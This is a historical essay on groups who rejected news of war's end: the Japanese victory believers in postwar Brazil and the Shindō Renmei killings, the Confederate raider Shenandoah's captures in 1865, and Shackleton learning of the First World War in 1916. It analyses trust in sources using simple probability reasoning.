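Japanese families had been coming to Brazil since 1908, at first to work on coffee farms, and most planned to save money and go home. Carvalho's *Japan's Second World War Victory* cites a survey of 12,000 of them, published in 1939, in which 85 per cent wanted to return to Japan. They settled together and ran their own schools. Many of these schools had pupils promise obedience before a portrait of the Emperor, according to Shoji's *The Failed Prophecy of Shinto Nationalism* (2008).

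The government of Getúlio Vargas, who ruled Brazil as a dictator from 1937, wanted immigrants to assimilate. In 1938 it stopped Japanese, Germans and Italians from running schools, and in 1940 it began censoring their newspapers. The last legal Japanese-language papers closed in 1941. Brazil broke off relations with Japan in January 1942, and after that Japanese people could not legally speak their language outside the home, travel within the country or meet in groups of more than three. The staff of the consulate, which had registered their births and settled their disputes, left that July.

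Most of the immigrants knew little Portuguese. According to the National Diet Library's *Split and antagonism in the Japanese community*, those who could read Brazilian newspapers dismissed them as Allied propaganda and trusted only the shortwave broadcasts from Tokyo. They did not consider that Japan might broadcast propaganda too. Discover Nikkei's *Exodus of Japanese Immigrants in South America* describes Tokyo Radio repeating the military's announcements every day, always implying that Japan was winning.

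The police would arrest anyone they caught with a radio, so few people listened for themselves. The anthropologist Seiichi Izumi later asked immigrants how they had learned about the end of the war. Carvalho reports that 64 per cent had relied on word of mouth, 20 per cent on shortwave or clandestine publications, and 3 per cent on Brazilian newspapers and radio. One hidden radio could supply news to a whole settlement, so neighbours who told the same story might all have got it from one listener.

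### Accepting the defeat, then rejecting it

News of Japan's surrender reached Brazil on 14 August 1945 in a broadcast from Japan. According to the National Diet Library, the immigrants who heard it were stunned but did not dispute it at first. Later, people began to insist that the news of defeat was false propaganda. Within a week a rumour had spread that the Allied fleet had been sunk in the Sea of Japan, and many Japanese celebrated in the streets.

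Some never accepted the news, even briefly. Seiichi Tomari, who became a leader of the squads that attacked defeatists, wrote in his diary on 15 August that it should have been a day of joy, but that people deceived by the United States were talking of surrender. A man who accepted the defeat, interviewed in Discover Nikkei's *Makegumi*, remembered a Brazilian lieutenant rushing into his office soon after the announcement with a rumour that colonists were planning a victory march.

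People could reject a report from the one source they trusted because the weight they gave it depended on who they thought was speaking, and they could change their minds about that later. Suppose a farmer starts with odds of 1 to 19 that Japan has lost. He cannot imagine Tokyo announcing a defeat that had not happened, so he thinks the broadcast 200 times as likely if Japan has lost as if it has won. His odds rise to 200 to 19, a probability of about 91 per cent. A few days later a neighbour suggests that the Americans made the broadcast. If the farmer now thinks it only twice as likely in defeat as in victory, his odds drop to 2 to 19, or just under 10 per cent, even though he has learned nothing more about the war itself.

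The broadcast was easy to doubt because, as Carvalho notes, the reception was bad and most immigrants had never heard the Emperor's voice before. Discover Nikkei's *Winners and losers* gives two other reasons for disbelief. People found it strange that the Emperor's sacred edict appeared in Portuguese in the newspapers, and they thought a government with 200,000 subjects in Brazil would surely have sent an envoy to tell them. Others argued that if Japan had lost, the Emperor and his ministers would have been executed or would have killed themselves. Onoda's group reasoned similarly about the voices they heard on their radio.

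Each month without an envoy was actually evidence of defeat, because a victorious Japan could easily have sent a delegation, while an occupied country with no embassy in Brazil would find it hard to send anyone. The believers dealt with this by expecting the delegation to arrive soon. In September a rumour spread that sixteen Japanese ships would be at the port of Santos on the 24th, and about two thousand people travelled there from the interior to meet them. When no ships came, a new rumour moved the landing to Rio de Janeiro, and the crowd set off for Rio. Families had sold everything they owned to make the journey. Others made flags so that a Japanese aircraft could find them, and some reported seeing it.

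### How many believed

The most careful estimate is that 85 per cent of the Japanese in the south of Brazil, where 96 per cent of them lived, believed Japan had won. It comes from research that Izumi and the sociologist Hiroshi Saitō did in 1952 and 1953, when the immigrants were describing beliefs they had held seven years earlier. Some may have been ashamed to admit that they had believed in victory, and others may have counted themselves as believers because they had kept quiet at the time. Carvalho also uses 90 per cent but does not explain where the figure comes from. *Winners and losers* gives 70 to 80 per cent and does not explain its method either.

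The membership of Shindō Renmei (the League of the Way of the Subjects), the largest of the victory societies, offers another estimate. Shoji reports that files the Brazilian police seized suggest it had 100,000 contributors and 60,000 sympathisers at its peak. The contributors alone would be 43 per cent of 230,000 people, and the two groups together 70 per cent. The share among adults would be higher, since the 230,000 include children. But some people may have paid out of fear or to please a neighbour, and the society may have exaggerated its numbers in its files. By either estimate, most of the 230,000 probably believed Japan had won, though 90 per cent may be too high.

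### Shindō Renmei and its newspapers

Shindō Renmei was already organised when the war ended. Silva's *Em nome do imperador* (2006) dates its founding to 1942. Carvalho traces it to a secret group that tried to stop Japanese farmers from producing silk and mint, which the United States was buying for its war effort. In 1943 members burned down a silkworm farm. The society took its final name in about 1945. Its leader, Junji Kikawa, was a retired colonel who had fought in the Russo-Japanese War and emigrated in 1933. In a manifesto of about 1944, he wrote that immigrants were still subjects of the Empire and that they could educate their children properly only in Japan or its Asian territories.

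With the consulate gone and the newspapers closed, the society took over much of their work. Jacobowitz (2024), in *A política do revanchismo*, says the society took over almost all of the community's media through secret meetings, radio transmissions and newsletters. According to *Accepting defeat*, in Maclean's, underground papers reported that the Japanese army had landed in California and would soon march on New York.

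Some of the supposed evidence of Japan's victory was forged. Rocha (2008), in *Empires of the sun*, describes faked orders from the Emperor and a photograph of the surrender ceremony on the battleship *Missouri*, altered so that the Americans seemed to be surrendering. Carvalho mentions another picture, in which President Truman bows to the Emperor. Forgers could make such fakes from genuine surrender photographs, which were the Allies' own evidence of victory.

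Many of the people who spread the reports believed them. A youth group in the colony of Monte Alegre started a handwritten newsletter called *Andes* on 1 August 1945. Its January 1946 issue announced that the holy war had ended in victory and freed the peoples of East Asia. Masayuki Fukasawa, who describes the newsletter in Discover Nikkei's *Information on Victory as Fake News*, met one of the young men involved, Mr Kami, who had kept his copies for seventy years. A note in red told readers to keep the newsletter away from foreigners. This secrecy protected them from the police, but it also kept the newsletter from outsiders who might have corrected it.

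### The men who brought the Emperor's edict

Community leaders, many of whom had accepted the defeat, feared that the believers would turn Brazilians against all Japanese. On 3 October 1945 one of them, the former diplomat Chibata Miyakoshi, received through the Red Cross a copy of the Emperor's edict ending the war and a message from Foreign Minister Tōgō to Japanese living abroad. He called a meeting at the Cotia agricultural cooperative, where the men agreed to circulate both texts.

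The edict had come in English, with a preamble in French, so Miyakoshi's group translated the Emperor's words back into Japanese. The settlements therefore received a text that was not in the Emperor's own wording, from men many farmers already distrusted for being rich. One believer called them upper-class gentlemen and accused them of translating it "for your own ends". Fearing for his safety, Miyakoshi gave up a plan to tour the settlements and posted printed copies instead. On 19 October his group asked the US consul general in São Paulo for recent newspapers and magazines from Japan. The publications arrived on 16 March 1946, nine days after the first of the well-known murders.

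On 7 March a gunman killed Ikuta Mizobe, who ran the cooperative in the town of Bastos. On 1 April other attackers killed Chūzaburō Nomura, who had headed an association for Japanese education, and tried to kill a former ambassador. On 2 June members of a squad shot Jinsaku Wakiyama, a retired army colonel who had signed the statement accepting defeat.

Silva reproduces two letters from the Wakiyama case, both written by Seijirō Mihara, a former journalist. In the first, headed "Advice to commit suicide", Mihara wrote that the enemy had surrendered unconditionally on 15 August 1945 and that treason deserved ten thousand deaths. In the second, he gave the squad's grounds for executing traitors. He told the police that Kamegorō Ogasawara, the squad's leader, had frightened him into writing them, though Silva suspects he may have been protecting himself. Mihara also said he firmly believed Japan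 had won, because he knew of no official notice that it had lost. Ogasawara, who ran a dyeing business, had visited Wakiyama as a friend, bringing presents, to learn how best to kill him. Shimpei Kitamura, a young fruit seller, delivered the first letter and started shooting when Wakiyama refused to kill himself.

A senior officer's word had helped persuade Ōba on Saipan and Onoda on Lubang to surrender. Wakiyama's rank did not help him, probably because he was living in Brazil and had heard about Japan's defeat in the same way as everyone else, whereas General Amō was carrying an order. The squad considered Wakiyama a traitor and thought his rank made the treason worse.

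Counts of the violence vary. Jacobowitz attributes 23 killings and 147 assaults to Shindō Renmei between January 1946 and January 1947. Rocha gives the same numbers but describes the 147 as injured, which may overstate the harm. Carvalho records 49 attacks between March 1946 and early January 1947, including fires and bombs.

### The portrait, the palace and the prison island

The Brazilian police borrowed a method from seventeenth-century Japan, where officials found hidden Christians by ordering suspects to step on a picture of Christ or the Virgin Mary. In São Paulo, officers told Japanese suspects to step on a photograph of the Emperor and wipe their shoes with the Japanese flag. Yoshio Someya, a farmer and language teacher, refused to do either. Officers beat the soles of his feet so badly that he had to crawl around his cell the next day, and they charged him with belonging to Shindō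 Renmei.

Ordering a man to tread on the Emperor's picture tested his loyalty to the Emperor rather than his belief about the war. A man who knew that Japan had lost could still refuse, and the defeat might make him refuse more firmly. The test could also strengthen the belief that Japan had won, because it made the officials who insisted on Japan's defeat look like the Emperor's enemies. In July 1946 a group of Japanese wrote anonymously to Brazil's minister of war that they would never forget the insult.

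José Carlos de Macedo Soares, who governed São Paulo for the federal government, tried to persuade the immigrants that Japan had lost. He had written about Japanese public life and thought Japanese people would believe a high official who spoke to them in person. On 19 July 1946 he gathered about six hundred of them at his palace, along with a cardinal, a general and the Swedish envoy, Ragnar Kumlin, whose government represented Japan's interests. Kumlin read out proof of Japan's defeat, including a message from Shigeru Yoshida, Japan's prime minister and foreign minister.

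Macedo Soares then asked the audience to sign a record of the meeting. A man called Omasa refused to sign anything that mentioned a Japanese surrender, because he believed the gods protected Japan and it could not lose. The only Japanese woman present suggested that the governor could stop the violence by announcing Japan's victory. He refused, but agreed to forbid newspapers from printing the words "unconditional surrender". Brazilian newspapers joked that the Japanese had lost in Asia but won at the palace. The ban probably did serious damage to Macedo Soares's own case, because he had no obvious reason to ban the phrase if the surrender was a fact, and a believer could easily take the ban as evidence that it wasn't.

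Less than two weeks later, a Japanese man killed a Brazilian in an argument in the town of Osvaldo Cruz, and crowds attacked Japanese homes for days. In August the assembly writing Brazil's new constitution came within one vote of banning Japanese immigration. Meanwhile, the police had been making mass arrests. Shoji cites police files naming 31,380 people, whom he describes in one place as prisoners and in another as people the police had arrested or merely questioned. The state sent some of them to a prison on Anchieta Island and ordered deportations that it never carried out.

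### How the belief faded

The defeat group also tried to get letters from home. In May 1946 it gave the US consulate a list of 52 people, including jailed members of Shindō Renmei, with the addresses of their relatives and friends in Japan. The list went to Washington and on to Japan, and the postcards arrived in December. The occupation authorities had reopened Japan's overseas mail in September, and the government asked radio listeners to write to anyone they knew in Brazil. People in Japan sent 572 postcards in September alone.

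A believer might suspect a trick, as Onoda's group later did with letters from their families. But unlike a man hiding in a forest, he could write back and ask questions.

The postcards probably came too late to change most people's minds. Izumi found that 90 per cent of the community had accepted the defeat by the end of 1946. If that is right, most of them gave up the belief during the year of the killings and arrests, before much mail had arrived. They had seen no ships, no envoy and no army in California. The new constitution, adopted in September, also ended the ban on Japanese newspapers, though the *Paulista Shimbun*, which sided with the defeat group, did not appear until January 1947. Once the police had broken up Shindō Renmei, people who already had doubts could voice them more safely. But believers may equally have kept quiet because of the arrests, which would make the 90 per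 cent figure too high. On 1 January 1947 another Japanese paper, *Burajiru Jihō*, still celebrated Japan's "Glorious Spring of Victory".

In March 1947 a committee began collecting money and goods for war victims in Japan. The National Diet Library says the defeat group started it and some of the victory group supported it, while Carvalho credits the leaders of the victory group. Only about a tenth of the community joined, but the collection gave believers a way to help hungry people in Japan without admitting they had been wrong. The quarrel lasted longer than the belief, and researchers found the two factions still in dispute in 1955. Decades later the town of Promissão still had two Japanese associations, one descended from each side.

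### Why so many believed it

The wartime bans left most immigrants without a reliable source of news. Better information evidently helped, since many of the leaders, who could read Portuguese, accepted the news of the defeat. But lack of information explains only part of what happened, because people also had to be willing to use what they learned. People had heard of the defeat on 14 August, and Carvalho doubts that many believers knew nothing about it.

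Silva and Shoji put more weight on schooling. Most immigrants had learned as children that the gods protected Japan and that it could not lose. Shoji applies the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger and two colleagues set out in 1956 after studying a failed prophecy. According to the theory, people whose deep commitment conflicts with the facts may reinterpret the facts and look for new converts. The theory fits the rapid reversal in August and the rumours that moved from port to port. It does not explain why Wakiyama, a career officer with at least as much training in loyalty as any farmer, accepted the defeat.

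Other scholars see the movement as a defence of Japanese identity against Brazilian persecution. But some Japanese in Hawaii and Peru also believed Japan had won, so Brazil's policies cannot be the whole cause of the belief. Persecution alone cannot explain the violence either. The United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent during the war, but the historian Jeffrey Lesser looked for Shindō Renmei there and in Canada and found no trace of it. Jacobowitz points to the immigrants' later arrival in Brazil. More than 160,000 of the 189,000 who came before the war arrived between 1921 and 1941, decades later than most of those in North America, and many had formed their political views while Japan was expanding its empire.

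They also had more reason to hope they could return to Japan. Francisca Vieira, whose work Silva reviews, argued that the immigrants put up with their wartime troubles because they thought the troubles were temporary, and that defeat would have made them permanent. The families who sold their farms and went to Santos to board a ship that did not exist clearly believed Japan had won. Once they had given up their land, they had even more to lose by admitting the defeat.

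Swindlers profited from this hope by selling tickets for the ships, land in the conquered territories and worthless old yen notes. In 1946 *Time*'s *Honorable Homicide* blamed the whole affair on them, reporting that they used terrorism to protect their market. Fraud probably kept the story going, but it worked only on people who already believed in the victory. Greed also doesn't explain the killers well, since they often gave themselves up to the police afterwards.

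Carvalho thinks class also mattered. Silk and the cooperatives had made some families rich during the war, and the squads' list of targets included businessmen but, as far as she could find, no poor farmers. Believers in Japan's victory called those who accepted its defeat greedy. But the richer immigrants were also the ones who knew Portuguese and publicly urged others to accept the defeat, so the squads may have chosen them for what they said rather than for their wealth.

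Belief in Japan's victory was already widespread in 1945, so the murders of 1946 cannot have created it, but they may have made it look more widespread than it was by scaring people who accepted the defeat into silence. Suppose a settlement has 50 adults who believe in victory and 50 who accept the defeat. If all the believers speak freely and 45 of the others keep quiet, a neighbour hears 50 voices for victory and 5 for defeat. Even if nobody threatens him personally, he may decide that the 50 must be right and start repeating what they say, and the next person then hears 51. Agreement could mislead even more here than it had among Onoda's men, because some people were hiding what they thought.

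### The "insane" faction

Postwar histories of the community were hard on the believers. Saitō and Yorihiko Kumasaka called the movement a collective delusion in the title of one study. Fukasawa complains in *Information on Victory as Fake News* that the histories labelled the victory group "insane" and left out its contributions. He argues that its members kept Japanese language and education alive in Brazil when better-off immigrants were giving in to the police.

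He is right that madness explains very little. Most believers attacked nobody, and they reached a false conclusion because they trusted their neighbours over a hostile press. He is less fair to the defeat group. He suggests that it sided with the authorities out of fear of revenge, but its members also had the simpler reason that Japan had lost, and some of them were killed for saying so.

In July 2024 the Brazilian government apologised for persecuting Japanese immigrants. ABC News' *Brazil apologizes for post-WWII persecution of Japanese immigrants* reports that the country's Amnesty Commission found that the state had sent 172 of them to a camp off the São Paulo coast, where guards mistreated and tortured them between 1946 and 1948. Kami, the young man with the secret newsletter, spent much of his later life campaigning for the return of a Japanese school that the government had seized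 in Santos. He told Fukasawa that a Japanese person remains Japanese anywhere, but when asked how often he had been back to Japan, he admitted with some embarrassment that he had never gone.

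## The Confederate warship Shenandoah in 1865

In 1865, the officers of the Confederate warship *Shenandoah* read about the Confederacy's defeat in San Francisco newspapers, and some did not believe it. The ship was a steamer with a full set of sails that Confederate agents had secretly bought in Britain in 1864. Its commander, James Waddell, had orders to destroy the New England whaling fleet. General Robert E. Lee surrendered the Confederacy's most important army at Appomattox, Virginia, on 9 April, but Waddell captured 24 American ships in the Bering Sea between 22 and 28 June.

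James Waddell, the ship's captain, had left Melbourne, his last port with regular news, on 18 February. When Lee surrendered at Appomattox, Waddell was at the Pacific island of Pohnpei, where he had just seized four whalers. He then sailed north into storms and ice. He could not have heard about the surrender in April, but by the last week of June he had newspapers that described it.

### The news on the captured ships

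In *The Final Gun*, Hughes follows that week through the journals the officers kept on board. On 22 June the *Shenandoah* captured two whalers from New Bedford, Massachusetts, the *Euphrates* and the *William Thompson*. The *William Thompson*'s captain told the officers about President Lincoln's assassination. They also read San Francisco newspapers that had come by way of Hawaii. The papers, dated up to 22 April according to Emerging Civil War's *Ending The War*, reported Lee's surrender and printed his correspondence with the Union commander, Ulysses Grant.

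First Lieutenant William Whittle had expected the South to lose Charleston, Savannah and perhaps Richmond, its capital, but he wrote of Lee's surrender, "I do not believe one single word." The ship's surgeon, Charles Lining, wondered how he could doubt it after seeing the letters. Midshipman John Mason thought there must be some truth in the news and worried about his family in Virginia.

The ship then crossed the 180th meridian, so the crew had a second 22 June and captured three more whalers that day. Jonathan Hawes, captain of the *Milo*, told Waddell that the war was over but had no document to prove it. In Symonds's account (*CSS Shenandoah Finally Surrenders*, 2022), Waddell demanded proof, and the whaling captain could say only that he had heard the news in San Francisco. The captain of the *Jireh Swift* told Waddell he did not believe the war was over, though he expected the South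 to give in eventually.

On 23 June they caught the *Susan Abigail*, a trading vessel straight from San Francisco. Its newspapers reported that Lee had surrendered, but some reports said he had joined another Confederate army in North Carolina and fought an indecisive battle there. The papers also carried a proclamation by the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, urging his people to fight on with renewed vigour. Two of the *Susan Abigail*'s men joined Waddell's crew and told Whittle that very little of the bad news was true.

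Symonds describes the second set of newspapers as more recent than the first. But Hughes dates the latest paper in the second set to 17 April, five days earlier than the latest one the officers had read the previous day.

Other accounts give different dates for these captures. *The Cruise of the Shenandoah* (Whittle, 1907), a memoir written more than forty years later, puts both the *William Thompson* and the *Susan Abigail* on 13 June. That cannot be right, because in the same memoir the ship leaves the Sea of Okhotsk on 14 June and enters the Bering Sea on the 16th. The date may be a misprint for 23 June. The journals are more reliable because they were written at the time.

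### The captures after 23 June

Waddell captured seven more whalers on 25 and 26 June. On the 28th he burned the *Waverly*, then found ten more ships near the Bering Strait. One of them, the *Brunswick*, had struck ice during the night, and the others were helping its crew and buying its equipment. The *Shenandoah* approached under an American flag, then fired a signal gun and raised the Confederate flag. Waddell's men captured all ten ships and burned eight. They used the other two to send the prisoners to San Francisco, after the captains had signed bonds promising that the owners would pay for the ships later.

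Waddell therefore captured eighteen ships after he had the *Susan Abigail*'s newspapers. *Mr. Adams to Mr. Seward*, a dispatch to Washington from the American minister in London, includes a letter in which an American consul counted nineteen captures after the news. The extra one is probably the *Susan Abigail* itself, which Waddell burned after its crew had told him about Lee's surrender.

Accounts also differ on when the *Shenandoah* fired the last shot of the war. Smithsonian magazine's *A Confederate Raider Fired the Final Shots of the Civil War* dates it to 22 June, when the crew fired two live shells to stop a whaler. Waddell's final report, quoted in Emerging Civil War's *Captain James Waddell of CSS Shenandoah* (2025), gives 28 June. Both dates may be right, since the shot on the 28th was only a signal.

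The Americans could be just as suspicious of news as the Confederates. When a French whaler warned the fleet that a raider was coming, Captain Ashley of the *Governor Troup* called the warning a "damned French trick" to get ahead of him in the whaling. The next day he saw ships burning to the north-east and fled.

Waddell turned south on 29 June, saying he feared the ice might trap him. A mate from a captured whaler, acting as his pilot, protested that he could find as many ships again within days. Hughes suspects that the bad news had begun to make Waddell nervous about his position.

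### An English captain

By Whittle's coordinates, the *Shenandoah* was far off the coast of Mexico on 2 August when the crew chased and boarded the *Barracouta*, a British merchant ship thirteen days out of San Francisco. Irvine Bulloch, the sailing master, checked its papers and asked for news of the war. The English captain asked which war he meant. When Bulloch explained, the captain said it had been over since April and asked what ship Bulloch came from. He then described the surrender of all the Confederate armies and the capture of President Davis, and his newspapers confirmed this.

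Nobody on the *Shenandoah* seems to have disputed the news. Whittle writes that because it came from an Englishman, "we could not doubt its accuracy". Waddell wrote to the British foreign secretary, Earl Russell, that he would have given the report little consideration if an Englishman's opinion had not confirmed it. The Spectator quoted his letter on 18 November.

An American captain whose ship was about to be burned had an obvious reason to say the war was over. If his claim was no stronger as evidence than the leaflet in the Luzon example, which had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a listener who began at even odds would become 60 per cent confident that the war was over. The English captain's ship was not at risk, since Waddell could not lawfully capture a neutral vessel. If the English captain would say the war was over nine times in ten when it was true but only once in a hundred when it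 was false, the ratio is 90, and the same listener would become about 99 per cent confident.

He had also given the news before he knew he was talking to Confederates. The news that convinced them was not meant for them, and neither was the newspaper that persuaded the soldiers on Corregidor.

His nationality did not make him an independent witness to the battles, because he had learned about them in San Francisco, probably from the same newspapers that Whittle distrusted. Waddell noted in his letter that the report came from an enemy's port. But the captain had been in the city two weeks earlier, when people there had had more than three months to discover whether the reports were false. He also told the officers that no Confederate army or government was left, whereas in June they had read that one army had surrendered. The same newspapers might have convinced the officers even if an American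 captain had brought them.

Waddell stopped all attacks on American property at once, recording the decision in the ship's log, and the crew stowed the guns below. He did not wait for an order, unlike Onoda, who stayed hidden on Lubang for seventeen days after he was nearly certain of peace. Confederate agents in Europe had written to Waddell in June telling him to cease hostilities, and the British government agreed to forward the letters through Nagasaki, Shanghai and Hawaii, but they never reached him.

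### Mixed evidence or a convenient choice

Waddell's best defence is that Lee's surrender did not end the war by itself. Other Confederate armies were still in the field, and the last force on land, under the Cherokee general Stand Watie, did not surrender until 23 June, the day Waddell took the *Susan Abigail*. Waddell also heard from one American captain that the war was over and from another that it was not. The second captain's word deserved some extra weight because he had nothing to gain by saying this to a man who was about to burn his ship.

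Suppose Waddell thought there was an 80 per cent chance that Lee had surrendered. If Lee had, he put the chance that the whole war was over by late June at 60 per cent, and if Lee had not, at 10 per cent. His overall probability of peace would be

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

With these invented figures, he could mostly believe the report about Lee and still think there was about an even chance that the war was continuing.

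Davis's proclamation gave him less support than he supposed. Davis issued it on 4 April, after losing Richmond but five days before Lee surrendered, so it showed at most that Davis was stubborn, not what he meant to do without Lee's army. In his memoir, Whittle remembers the proclamation as saying that the surrender would only make the South fight harder, which it could not have said before the surrender happened. He had reversed the two events in his memory, which made the June captures easier to justify.

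Whittle also believed the proclamation but not the surrender, though he read about both in Northern newspapers. This was partly reasonable, because an enemy editor had less reason to invent a defiant proclamation by Davis than a Northern victory. But the editors' readers in California would soon have found out if Lee was still fighting, and the newspapers had printed the generals' letters. Lining recognized how strong this evidence was, while Whittle read the same pages and dismissed it by citing the enemy's "propensities for falsehood".

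The British press mostly thought that Waddell had chosen what to believe. An earlier despatch, also titled *Mr. Adams to Mr. Seward*, includes an article of 8 November 1865 in which *The Times* asked why he had not gone to the nearest neutral harbour to check the report. *The Spectator* wrote on 11 November that by "reliable information" he meant information on which he chose to rely. It added that the New Bedford whalers had reportedly left port only after hearing clear news of peace, so the first ship he captured must have carried plenty of proof. The whalers are very unlikely to have left that late, because a ship could hardly have sailed from Massachusetts around Cape Horn to the Bering Strait in the ten weeks after Appomattox. Most of them probably knew little more than Waddell did.

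*The Times* asked a better question. Sailing to a neutral port would have taken up much of the short Arctic season, but Waddell could have checked the news more quickly by asking neutral ships. The whalers he met on the second 22 June included a French ship and a couple of Hawaiian ones. According to the affidavit of William Temple, a seaman on the *Shenandoah*, the crew also spoke to an English ship from Sydney while the first two prizes were still burning. They pretended to be a Russian warship, and Temple does not mention anybody asking about the war. The neutral captains may have had no later news, but asking them would have taken only a few minutes. Waddell said afterwards that an Englishman's word had convinced him, so it counts against him that he apparently didn't ask the English ship about the war.

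Temple also says that the crew of a Hawaiian brig told them, a few days after the last captures, that Lee had surrendered and Lincoln was dead. If so, a neutral source had confirmed the report that Whittle rejected, but had not told them that the war was over. But Temple had a grievance, because he had received less than half his wages, and he gets some details of the captures wrong.

Waddell's next plans suggest that he really thought the war was still on. Symonds writes that Waddell planned to slip into San Francisco Bay at night, seize the Union ironclad there and demand money from the city. Whittle mentions only a hope of catching steamships off the coast. Either plan would have been reckless if Waddell had known that his government was gone, and he had already done enough damage to the whaling fleet to go home satisfied.

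He was less honest afterwards. He told Russell that he had not known of the South's serious reverses until 2 August. But according to the journals, his officers had been reading about them since 22 June, and by his own later account he had discussed the war with the captains he captured. He had a reasonable doubt about whether the war was over, but he seems to have avoided finding out while there were whalers within reach. In Smithsonian magazine, the historian Laura June Davis describes officers like him as die-hards who had not seen the South's destruction because they had spent long months at sea.

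### What believing would cost

A warship could lawfully burn enemy merchant ships only on behalf of a government at war. Without such a government, its crew might be pirates, whom any navy could seize and any court could hang. After the war the European powers stopped recognising the Confederacy as a belligerent. Palmer, Collier and Phillimore, the British government's legal advisers, thought that, on the face of it, a court could treat the *Shenandoah* as a pirate ship. Adams wrote in another letter to Russell that Britain had decided by October to detain the ship in port or capture it at sea.

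Each capture gave Waddell more to answer for if he accepted that the war was over. If he had accepted it on 22 June, he could have said truthfully that he had burned his earlier prizes in ignorance. By 2 August he had 22 more to explain, 18 of them taken after a second set of newspapers reached him. Whittle compared the dates and saw that they had done most of their destruction after the fighting at home had stopped.

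The crew nevertheless believed the *Barracouta*'s captain at once, when doing so had become most dangerous. This is hard to reconcile with the view that they believed only what suited them. The evidence was much stronger by then, and they also had less to gain by doubting it because they no longer had a whaling fleet within reach.

Waddell sailed 17,000 miles to Liverpool to avoid surrendering to the United States, and kept away from other ships on the way. He arrived on 6 November and handed the *Shenandoah* to the Royal Navy. Two days later the British freed everyone aboard who was not a British subject, and the many British sailors in the crew got ashore by claiming to be Southerners.

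On 9 December *Harper's Weekly* printed a cartoon of Waddell as Rip Van Winkle, the character in Washington Irving's story who falls asleep before the American Revolution and wakes twenty years later. American Battlefield Trust's *The Old Rip of the Shenandoah* explains it as a joke about how long the news took to reach him. The cartoon was kinder to Waddell than *The Times* had been, because it implied that he had missed news he had actually read.

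Temple's affidavit gave the British government its first evidence that Waddell had heard about the surrender in June. On 9 January 1866 the Crown's Law Officers advised that it was not enough to prosecute him for piracy. They noted that no newspaper or other printed source appeared to have backed up what the prisoners told him. They also thought a jury might well doubt that he had believed such improbable news, and without that belief he lacked the guilty intent the crime required. The journals of the Shenandoah's officers would have shown that newspapers had backed up the prisoners' account. But a defence lawyer could have used the same journals, because Whittle had written on 22 June that he did not believe a word of Lee's surrender.

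## Expeditions that came home to a changed world

Unlike Onoda, who went on fighting a war that had ended, the British explorer Ernest Shackleton assumed that the First World War was over when it was not. On 20 May 1916 he walked into a Norwegian whaling station on South Georgia, an island in the South Atlantic, and asked the manager when the war had ended. The manager told him that it was still going on, and Shackleton accepted the correction.

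Shackleton had planned to cross Antarctica on foot. According to *Ernest H. Shackleton*, an online history of his expeditions, the King was due to inspect his ship, the *Endurance*, at the start of August 1914 but cancelled at the last moment. Britain entered the war on 4 August. Shackleton offered his ships and men to the navy, but the Admiralty told him to go ahead, and the *Endurance* left Plymouth on the 8th. The party's last news of the war dated from October, about when the ship left Buenos Aires.

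The ice trapped the *Endurance* and then crushed it. The men camped on drifting floes, then took three small boats to Elephant Island, off the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula, arriving in April 1916. Shackleton left 22 of them there and sailed on with five others to South Georgia to get help. They landed on the wrong side of the island, so Shackleton crossed the mountains with Frank Worsley and Tom Crean.

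### "When was the war over?"

Shackleton describes their arrival in *South* (1919), in the chapter that the Standard Ebooks edition titles *Across South Georgia*. At first it was the whalers who had trouble believing what they heard. Two boys saw the three men and ran. The man in charge of the wharf repeated their claim to have come over the island "in a tone of entire disbelief". The manager, Sorlle, recognized Shackleton's voice but took him for the mate of another ship. When Shackleton gave his name, Sorlle put out his hand and asked them in.

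Then came the question about the war. "Millions are being killed," Sorlle answered. "Europe is mad. The world is mad."

Few people in 1914 had expected the war to last for years. Shackleton knew he had been away a long time, so he guessed, wrongly, that it had ended. But he put the guess to Sorlle as a question and gave it up as soon as he heard the answer.

The details took longer to absorb. In *The Rescue*, the next chapter, Shackleton lists what "almost stunned" them: the armies stuck in trenches, poison gas and liquid fire, submarine warfare, the Gallipoli campaign, the sinking of the liner *Lusitania*, and the Germans' execution of Edith Cavell, a British nurse. Anyone suspicious could have taken some of this for propaganda, and British propagandists did make heavy use of Cavell and the *Lusitania*. Shackleton writes only that it was hard to imagine nearly two years of such a war, and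 that he felt like a man risen from the dead "to a world gone mad".

Shackleton soon had other people to ask. The next morning Sorlle took him by launch to Husvik, a nearby station, where he already knew the magistrate. Captain Thom, an old friend of the expedition, was also there, loading his ship with oil for British munitions factories. Less than two weeks later Shackleton was in the Falkland Islands, which had a telegraph cable to London, and the Admiralty told him it had no suitable ship to send for his men.

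Shackleton treated some of Sorlle's news as unconfirmed. Sorlle had also heard that the *Aurora*, the expedition's second ship, had broken away from its winter quarters on the far side of Antarctica and drifted to New Zealand, with no word of the party it had left ashore. Shackleton calls this a rumour and says he had to wait for a definite report in the Falklands, though it made him hurry. Sorlle knew the *Aurora* story only second-hand and without details, whereas everybody on South Georgia knew about the war.

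Shackleton's men on Elephant Island knew no more of world events than he had, and the party the *Aurora* had left behind would not hear the news until January 1917. Shackleton overlooked both groups when he supposed that no other civilised men could have been so ignorant.

### The news reaches Elephant Island

Shackleton reached Elephant Island on 30 August 1916 in the *Yelcho*, a small Chilean steamer, after ice had turned back three other ships. Frank Wild, whom he had left in charge of the men there, had rolled up his sleeping bag every morning and told them that the Boss might come that day.

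The men expected a rescue but did not believe every sign of one. They had agreed that a relief ship would fire a gun as it came near. But the glacier beside their camp cracked like a gun whenever ice fell from it, and Wild told Shackleton that after a while they "got to distrust these signals". On the second rescue attempt, Shackleton's ship fired a gun and nobody on the island responded. They may not have heard it, since ice had stopped the ship about twenty miles away. If they did, they probably took it for the glacier. Nobody was trying to fool them, but the sound of a gun had become nearly worthless as evidence of a ship, much as a leaflet was nearly worthless as evidence to the soldier on Luzon.

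The *Rangitikei Advocate*, a New Zealand newspaper, reported on 12 September 1916 that the men's first question to their rescuers was when the war had ended. Shackleton had asked the same thing at Stromness in nearly the same words, so a reporter may have confused the two occasions. But the men had left with the same information as Shackleton, and it is at least as likely that they had also guessed the war was over. They cannot have asked the question on the beach, because Shackleton hurried everybody aboard within an hour and writes that there was no time to exchange news.

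The men had plenty of time on the ship to catch up. Frank Hurley, the expedition's photographer, wrote in his diary the next day that war news, magazines and cablegrams would tell them everything they had missed, according to extracts published by Mystic Seaport. In the chapter *Elephant Island*, Shackleton quotes another diary entry from the rescue: "We are like men awakened from a long sleep." The writer said they were trying to gain all at once a perspective that everybody else had built up over two years, and that there were events they would never hear about.

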